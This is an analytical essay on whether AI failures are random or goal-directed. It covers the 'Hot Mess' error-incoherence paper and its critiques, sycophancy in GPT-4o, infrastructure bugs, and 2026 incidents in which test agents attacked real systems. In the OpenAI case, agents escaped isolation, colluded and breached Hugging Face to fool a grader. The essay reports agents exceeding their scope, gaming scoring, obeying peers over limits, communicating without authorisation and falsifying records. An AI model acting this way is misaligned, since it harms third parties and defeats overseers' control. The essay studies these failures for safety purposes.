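The clearest result is that, across the tasks, questions that drew longer reasoning or more actions had higher error incoherence. More mistakes don't automatically raise error incoherence, although one commenter called the result trivially obvious because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. On a single pass/fail test, failing more often lowers it. It rises when the failures move to tests that the model sometimes passes. For example, a model that always passes one test and always fails another has an error incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each of them half the time has the same overall pass rate but an error incoherence of 0.5.

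Hägele and colleagues also compared longer-than-median attempts at a question with shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Question difficulty can't explain this, but length may be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause, since an attempt that has gone wrong may take longer to finish. Consistent with this, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the team raised the reasoning budget in the models' settings.

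Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When the team repeated the test with two other families of open models, errors on the hardest MMLU questions tended to become more random with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

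In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. However, the team ran these models without randomness, so the same starting point always led to the same path. The variance here measures how much the endpoints differ across starting points, so a perfectly repeatable model could still count as incoherent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model behaves differently from one run to the next.

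Averaging several answers reduced error incoherence, as theory predicts. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed about the same. If a model starts with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4, its error incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 1 and the error incoherence to 0.5. Averaging 32 cuts them to 0.125 and 0.11, so bias makes up most of the remaining error. Agents often can't use this method because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone and retried.

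### The inference about industrial accidents

In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. They expect people to give more capable systems longer tasks. Since longer tasks go with more random errors, they expect more failures of this kind and fewer that serve a stable goal.

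They still think goal errors matter. As a system gets better at its training objective, both its randomness and its departures from that objective should shrink, but any flaw in the objective itself would remain. They therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking and badly chosen objectives. They believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so the results can't show how common such flaws are.

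The measured error depends heavily on the target. If the wholesaler scores its assistant against the number of late deliveries, the assistant has hardly any error. If it scores the assistant against what the manager wants, nearly all of the error is bias, because the assistant cancels the orders every time.

Benchmark targets can be wrong too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found material faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4%. If a model writes correct code and a faulty test rejects it every time, the measure records a systematic error by the model. Hägele and colleagues assume that their targets contain no such mistakes, so their SWE-bench results probably overstate the models' bias.

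The team also gives a theoretical reason to expect random errors. A language model moves through a vast space of possible states as it writes, and only a tiny fraction of the systems that could move through that space steadily optimise one thing. This argument has the same weakness as the argument from counting wrong designs. Systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training routinely produces them. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and replied that every useful property takes work to instil. That is fair, but AI companies are already working hard to build agents that can pursue a task for days.

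### The February 2026 critique

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on LessWrong in February 2026, objected first to the use of a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly accurate, but its error incoherence is very close to 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. One of the researchers replied that the first model would still be preferable, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from run to run.

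That reply is less comforting when the misbehaviour is serious but infrequent. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to selected questions about 20% of the time. If the rate were the same for every question and a judge marked each answer only as aligned or misaligned, the model's error incoherence would be 0.8. On a pass/fail scale, misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than half of a model's runs counts as mostly random, however purposeful it is when it occurs.

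The critique also argued that bias from a lack of skill is different from bias towards a wrong goal. The smallest optimiser models ended up in the wrong place because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. A measure of bias therefore combines capability errors with goal errors. Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem in the CoinRun experiment by counting the two separately.

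*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% of them all ten times. It therefore failed about 22% of the tasks every time and was inconsistent on about 42%. If each attempt counts simply as a success or a failure, the agent's error incoherence is at most about 0.26, and it is that high only if the agent succeeded about 60% of the time on the inconsistent tasks. By this measure most of its error is systematic, even though most people would call the agent erratic. This is because the tasks it always failed make up so much of the total error, and it most likely failed them because they were too hard for it.

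The critique's remaining major objection was that the tests can't detect a hidden goal. One of the researchers answered that a scheming model, one that hides its real aim, would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about the same unintended outcome. This is true once the model acts on its aim, but while it is still hiding, it gives the same answers as an honest model, and its remaining mistakes may be just as random.

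A commenter who defended the paper made a better case for its relevance. According to one theory of AI risk, general skill at planning will carry over to new situations more reliably than the intended goal does. A system like that should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the right. If capable models fail inconsistently, that is evidence against the theory. The same commenter thought a good summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems, which seems about right.

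### What the researchers changed

In a first reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of the critique, writing that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team hadn't studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run agree with one another. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions.

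The team revised both *The Hot Mess of AI* and its blog post. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still has the older wording, in which longer reasoning makes models more incoherent. In the revised abstract, longer reasoning makes models' failures more incoherent, and the measure is now called error-incoherence. In the blog post, the team changed "evidence" to "a piece of evidence" and added a paragraph explaining that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. That paragraph replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous, and the warning was worth keeping.

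The main inference didn't change. Both abstracts end by suggesting a future in which AIs sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

The two sides also continued to disagree about the effect of model size. The critique said that in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. One of the researchers replied that error incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings. But those two were the optimiser experiment and a 2023 survey of people's impressions. The third, the only one that measured language models, gave a mixed result, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that larger models fail more randomly.

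### Different failures behind the same number

Another LessWrong post argued that the measure doesn't distinguish between three kinds of failure. An agent may read a safety instruction early on and lose track of it after thousands of words of other work. It may never learn about a danger because it didn't ask a question or check a file. Or it may understand the situation fully and still make the wrong choice, perhaps because it badly resolves a conflict between two of its principles.

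The post proposed a way to separate them. Researchers would take a failed run and repeat the instruction just before the harmful step. If the agent then behaved well, it had probably lost track. If it didn't, they would give it an explicit way to ask for more information. If it still failed after both changes, that would point to a problem with its values. The author hadn't run the test, but predicted that lost instructions cause most of the randomness in long runs and that bad values are the rarest cause so far.

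The distinction is useful because the first two failures are capability errors and the third may be a goal error, but the proposed test probably wouldn't separate them cleanly. A reminder to put safety first might also restrain an agent with poor values, just as an employee who cuts corners behaves better when the manager has just mentioned safety. And if an agent resolves the same conflict badly every time, the error will appear as bias and won't contribute to incoherence.

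### Measurements on newer models

Nobody seems to have published error incoherence figures for the models released later in 2026. The closest research measures reliability, meaning whether a system succeeds every time. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven recent models on 100 difficult coding tasks, five times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. The best coding models are therefore still far from dependable on work this hard, but these totals don't show whether a model misses the same requirement each time or a different one.

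One could estimate error incoherence from repeated runs like these, but five runs per task would make the estimate too low. The average of only a few runs depends partly on luck, so some of the random scatter looks like bias. A model with purely random errors would score about 0.8 on average with five runs and about 0.97 with 30.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it takes a similar path and whether it uses similar resources. For goal errors, it matters which of these researchers compare. The wholesaler's assistant might cancel a late order on Monday and record another as already delivered on Tuesday. Comparing its methods would suggest that it was inconsistent, but comparing the results would show that the late deliveries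 disappeared every time.

### Random errors and irreversible actions

Random errors rarely produce a long sequence of coordinated actions. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and an erratic system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the required action at each step. The chance that it takes all ten in a given attempt is 1 in 10³⁰. A skilled system that was trying to cause the disaster might succeed on its first attempt.

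Randomness offers much less protection when a single action can cause the harm, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's patient records. An erratic system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this at each step has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 1,000 steps. High error incoherence is therefore mildly reassuring about harms that require a long series of coordinated steps, such as seizing power, but not about single-step harms.

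Even the mild reassurance depends on a model's errors being inconsistent within a run as well as between runs, which the team didn't test. A model could adopt a different bad goal in each run and pursue it competently. One commenter thought such a system would be unstable because it might undermine its own work as its goals changed. But if a single run lasts long enough to do permanent damage, a different goal in the next run won't undo it.

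The measure indicates which safeguards are likely to work. For example, before an agent does anything irreversible, its operator could start a second, independent run and go ahead only if both runs choose the same action. If the agent's error incoherence on such decisions is 0.9, the second run will catch about nine in ten of its mistakes. If it is 0.1, the second run will usually repeat the mistake, and the operator will need a different kind of check.

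## Case reports from systems in use and under test

Published accounts of real failures can help show whether people would notice an AI system's errors in practice and what those errors would damage. Repeated runs on benchmark questions can show how a model errs, but not these two things. The accounts can establish that a kind of failure happens and how it unfolded, but not how often it happens, because companies write up only the failures they notice and decide to disclose. The useful questions about each case are whether the system kept its abilities, whether its errors leaned in one direction, whether anyone noticed in time, and what the system could affect.

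### Faults that garbled the output

On 20 February 2024, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical replies. A language model represents words and parts of words as numbers, estimates how likely each is to come next, and picks one partly at random. According to *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a notice on OpenAI's status page, an update meant to improve the service introduced a bug into the picking step. On some configurations of graphics chips, the bug made the model choose slightly wrong numbers, which produced the nonsensical replies.

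OpenAI started investigating users' reports at 11:40 p.m. UTC, identified the problem seven minutes later and declared the service normal at 7:14 a.m., about seven and a half hours after the investigation began. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses* puts the declaration at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, nine hours later than OpenAI does. This is probably a mix-up, since 7:14 a.m. UTC was 11:14 p.m. in California. OpenAI didn't say what share of users received nonsense.

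This is close to the harmless bug the second commenter had in mind in 2015. The bad replies were useless, they weren't biased in any particular direction, and anyone who read one could tell that something was wrong. The chatbot could also do little except display text. The same bug might be harder to spot in the wholesaler's assistant, because an order for 70 crates looks as sensible as an order for 40.

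Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that did less damage to each answer and took much longer to find. All were in the infrastructure that runs the company's Claude models, not in the models themselves.

| Fault | When | Published share | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August 2025; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers |
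| A misconfiguration made very unlikely words probable | 25 August to 2 September | None | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | From about 25 August; rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | None | Erratic quality |

The first fault grew when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because people send many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 50 would have about a one in three chance of it happening at least once. The chances weren't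 actually independent, because once a user's request had reached a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. Some people were therefore affected much more than the average suggests.

The third fault had been hidden for months. Two parts of the program did their arithmetic at different levels of precision and could disagree about which word was most likely. When they did, the program sometimes dropped that word from consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, but it had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut could return completely wrong results, but only with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, and even turning on debugging tools could change its behavior.

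Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. These capability errors had no consistent direction, but they lasted for weeks because the model kept most of its ability, and fairly careful testing can miss a fault that makes a system only slightly worse.

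### A model that learned to please

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that left the model fluent and capable but made it far too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

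OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In an invented example, suppose a reply's total is its main score plus a weight times its user approval score. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. At a weight of 0.2, the honest reply wins by 9 to 7.8. Two changes each add 0.2 to the weight. A team that tested either change alone would see the honest reply still win, by 10 to 9.6, but with both changes the flattering reply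 wins by 11.4 to 11.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users' response was positive. The user trial measured whether users were pleased, and training had just made the model better at pleasing them, so a good result was nearly guaranteed.

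The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them will have used the new version.

This was at least partly a goal error by the test in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The model could still give honest advice, since the version before it had done so, but its behaviour fitted the goal of winning immediate approval better than the goal of being useful. The error skewed replies in the same direction across a great many conversations. It could do harm only through what people did after reading the replies, but people who ask about their health or relationships can be hurt by acting on bad advice.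 OpenAI published no estimate of the harm.

People caught GPT-4o's flattery, a goal error, in about three days, whereas Anthropic's routing fault lasted a month, so goal errors are not always harder to notice. The flattery was extreme, and users were posting examples of it. A slightly too agreeable model might have gone on pleasing its testers for a long time. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update.

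### Simple programs with real power

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed at least six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987, killing several of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds, only part of the software registered the correction. The machine could then fire the strong beam with no target in the way. In a second fault, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which caused the program to skip a safety check.

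No part of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had a wrong goal, and its software was simple even for the time. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same faults, but it had independent hardware that blocked the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. The designers of the Therac-25 left out those hardware locks and relied on the software, and almost the same fault became lethal.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new trading code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function nobody had used for years. On the eighth server, the switch activated that old function, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. It produced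 about four million trades from 212 customer orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to stop the losses removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which made the problem worse.

Knight's software could no longer keep count but could still trade very fast, and that combination lost about $10 million a minute. The bug degraded the system, as bugs usually do, but a degraded system can still do whatever its working parts allow.

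These cases support a serious objection to the idea that only goal errors matter. OODA Loop quotes a warning that "mediocre computer programs can cause significant damage if left unchecked", with stock market crashes and driverless cars as examples. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, wrote that the harm current AI could do was limited by the power people put directly under its control. On this view, the first step in judging how bad an error will be is to look at what the system controls. They point out that a machine that kills when it works correctly, such as an autonomous weapon, is far more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions.

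They also draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Operators can't follow what is happening, so their attempts to help may make the accident worse, as Knight's engineers found. A rival school studies organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident, and credits their training, redundancy and culture of vigilance. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two views. On this account, a good safety record makes staff complacent, they slowly drift away from written procedure, and the organisation becomes prone to accidents it would once have prevented.

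People who worry mainly about goal errors can reply that harm from ordinary faults is usually limited and teaches people something. The Therac-25 could injure only the patient it was treating. Knight's program did nothing to prevent staff from stopping it, and its losses could hurt investors and counterparties but not end civilisation. In both cases people could find the fault and change how they built or supervised such systems. Although some of these failures were terrible, they were benign in Bostrom's terms.

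The reply is right about most software today, but it relies on two conditions that can change. The limit on harm comes from what people connect the program to, so it disappears if they connect a faulty program to something without one. People can also be slow to learn from failures. The Therac-25's manufacturer at first insisted that its machine couldn't have overdosed anyone, and about 19 months passed between the first known overdose and the last.

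### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to find out how well it can break into computers. The tests usually take place in a closed network with invented targets, and the agent's task is to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, that proves it got in.

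Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products.

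| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the target was real | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually recognised that it was real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected it early, then convinced itself otherwise | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Recognised it late in the run | Stopped |

The first of these incidents was the most serious. Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 released harmful software on the public internet, where it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.

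Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means the software and settings around the model. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The operational explanation is convincing, because the company and its partner left the connection open and then told the models it was closed. The account of Opus 4.7 is less convincing. Anthropic says that models that kept going after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

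The table's last row is also limited evidence. The model that stopped was the newest, which Anthropic finds encouraging, but this is a single good result, and the three models faced different scenarios. Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident.

Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own, and the two affected organisations it could reach by the end of July had not detected the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident that the first review missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and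 found no other case as serious. The UK AI Security Institute has reported a separate incident in its own testing of Mythos 5. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real target. The review covered runs in which a model might have had internet access, and in many of them it presumably had none. A more useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which the model could reach a real target.

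### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's case involved more agents and worse behaviour. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios, citing OpenAI's technical account.

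METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that couldn't be completed as intended because the software they had to break into had no usable weakness of the required kind. The agents found another way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them, so they set out to learn how the program worked and how to fool it. METR concluded that this was the main motive for the attack.

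The belief was false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

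OpenAI also made errors. It didn't run its programs that check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't grasp how much this mattered. Training had also rewarded some agents for increasingly elaborate cheating. The instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

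OpenAI lists the agents' errors as cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and habitually adopting one another's goals. One agent paused because the attack seemed to go beyond its instructions, but continued when another agent told it to, treating a peer's message as official permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

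In a shorter summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents seemed motivated mostly to deceive the scoring program and only rarely to deceive people. The case therefore looks more like that of the models that learned to cheat on coding tests than like a hidden plan against humanity, although the victims' systems were just as compromised.

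The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to analyse these largely with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential material. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record, though only in small and obvious trials. The counts of agents and messages are probably roughly correct. The findings about motive are less certain because they depend on agents' written reasoning and on software that summarised it.

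*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticised the company's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and treating the problem as "mostly prosaic". OpenAI's shorter account does quote the agents and calls their behaviour misaligned, so the company doesn't blame everything on its settings. The remaining disagreement is over whether better monitoring, isolation and training against these particular habits will be enough.

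### A fault outside the agent

The Anthropic cases show how easily a bug can be dangerous while leaving a model's ability intact, which the second commenter in 2015 thought unlikely. The fault was in the setup around the model, and it gave the model access to things it was never supposed to reach.

A fault of this kind can remain harmless in a test environment for years if the programs inside are too weak to exploit it. Suppose one run in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake, and an agent with such a connection attacks a real system one time in 20. That makes one attack in every 20,000 runs. If the agent is too weak to succeed, the number is zero, although the configuration is just as bad. Old configuration faults therefore become more dangerous as models improve, even when the configuration stays the same.

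Neither "capability error" nor "goal error" describes the whole event. The open connection was a software fault, so the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the case as a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. The models did the assigned task well while holding a false belief about where they were, which differs from ChatGPT's malfunction in 2024. That belief was a capability error, and the harm they caused while they held it was a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense.

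That description fits the internal research model, which stopped when it learned the truth, but not Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after learning it. Opus 4.7 put the assigned task ahead of limits its developers would have wanted it to respect. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It had the correct explanation but found reasons to reject it, and a strong push to finish the task may have made it more likely to accept the convenient belief. If so, the goal error helped produce the capability error, and separating the two would be somewhat artificial.

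OpenAI's agents caused more of the trouble themselves than Anthropic's models did, because they defeated controls meant to contain them rather than using a path that people had left open. OpenAI's main failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Missing safeguards explain why the attack got so far, but not why hundreds of agents joined it even though many of them recognised that it was outside their task.

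The LessWrong post on kinds of failure proposed replaying the runs, which could partly separate the causes. Once the model had found a real system, researchers would tell it truthfully that the network was live and the target off limits. If it still attacked, a false belief couldn't be the main explanation. Anthropic thinks that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its instructions had said clearly which systems were in scope. That is plausible, but the developers in these cases didn't realise that a warning was needed, and a model that behaves well only after an explicit warning remains dangerous wherever that happens.

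The incidents also fit the hopeful reply that people can learn from ordinary faults in time, since nobody died, the companies changed their procedures, and other developers had a reason to check their own tests. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by another of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The worry is reasonable, because these agents left a vast written record of their reasoning and made little effort to hide it, and later agents may leave less of a record and try harder to hide it.

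Outsiders should soon be better able to check what companies say about their own failures. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees now have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish findings about incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

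## Incident counts and expert surveys

Incident databases and expert surveys come closer than case reports to showing how common each kind of failure is. Two recent projects use the same list of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which grouped 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. One project sorts reported incidents by risk. The other, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts how much harm each risk might do.

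### Two categories of failure

Two of the 24 categories roughly match the distinction between goal errors and capability errors. Category 7.1 is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", with reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation listed as possible causes. Category 7.3 is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that don't perform reliably under varying conditions. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin would belong in 7.1, and the night ChatGPT produced gibberish would belong in 7.3.

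The match isn't exact, because a model that misjudges an ethical question could go in either 7.1 or 7.3. Category 7.1 includes conflict with ethical standards, and the definition of 7.3 mentions areas that require moral reasoning. Other categories also contain errors of both kinds. "False or misleading information" is about systems that inadvertently spread falsehoods, which is mostly a capability error. "Dangerous capabilities" (7.2) covers mass harm from powerful systems, whether caused by a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction.

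### What the incident record contains

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about AI mishaps. A language model reads the reports and assigns each incident to one of the 24 categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers 2015 to 2025, the "overwhelming majority" of incidents in domain 7, which contains both categories, belong to 7.3. Publicly reported incidents therefore involve far more systems that fail to work than systems that pursue unwanted goals.

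Neither kind of failure accounts for most of the recorded harm, though. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, more incidents fall under malicious actors than under any other domain, with system failures second. About half of all incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. In a typical fraud, the harm comes from the user, and the AI works as that user intends.

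According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share for fraud and scams rose. The number of capability and robustness failures may still have risen, because the total number of incident reports grew. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that it grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, 100 incidents would become 225 in two years, and a category whose share fell from 40% to 20% would still grow from 40 incidents to 45.

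### What the counts leave out

Reporting is voluntary, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Errors that are hard to notice are probably missing most often. A car crash can make the news the same day, but the wholesaler's assistant had the best punctuality figures in the company's history, so it wouldn't appear in the database until somebody worked out what it was doing. Only 2% of the recorded incidents happened before a system's release, although much of the clearest evidence of goal errors comes from training and testing.

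The classification of incidents is also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classify ten incidents, then compared their answers with those of eight language models. The reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best models matched the human level of agreement on most questions, but for severity that level is a low standard.

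The pilot provides even less evidence about the boundary between 7.1 and 7.3. The team chose one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so only two of the ten came from domain 7. The tracker also allows only one category per incident, even for a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved both missing safeguards and agents that ignored limits. The team plans a larger validation study and will then reclassify the whole database.

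A better database would still have no entry for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If AI had a one in six chance of causing a catastrophe in any five-year period, the chance of getting through the eleven years from 2015 to 2025 without one would still be about two in three. A clean record therefore can't rule out a risk of that size, and it is even weaker evidence if the systems are becoming more capable and people are giving them more control.

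### The Delphi study

Researchers often use expert judgement when there is no track record. A Delphi study collects it anonymously over several rounds, showing participants the group's answers and reasons between rounds so that they can revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

The team recruited by direct email, referrals from other participants, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Of 826 people it invited by email or referral, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America.

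Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For 7.1, 125 people claimed expertise, and for 7.3, 127 did. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The team defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
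| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

On this scale, the Therac-25 overdoses were substantial and Knight Capital's trading loss was severe. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot and left a gap. The top level requires much less harm than Bostrom's existential catastrophe. Its two thresholds, a million deaths and $100 billion, are far from equivalent, since equating them would value each life at only $100,000.

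Each expert answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further AI-specific precautions, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective steps. Under pragmatic mitigations, the experts on average gave AI pursuing its own goals a 9% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. This was 8 percentage points lower than their average under business as usual, so that average was about 17%.

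With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) wasn't one of those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. Although 7.3 dominates the incident record for domain 7, the experts' estimates for the two categories are therefore at most about four percentage points apart. Neither category was among the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, so both averaged no more than 3.44 out of 5.

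Differences of a few percentage points don't mean much here. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe in the top five, at 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. Experts may also have imagined different policies when they read "pragmatic mitigations", because the team kept the description short.

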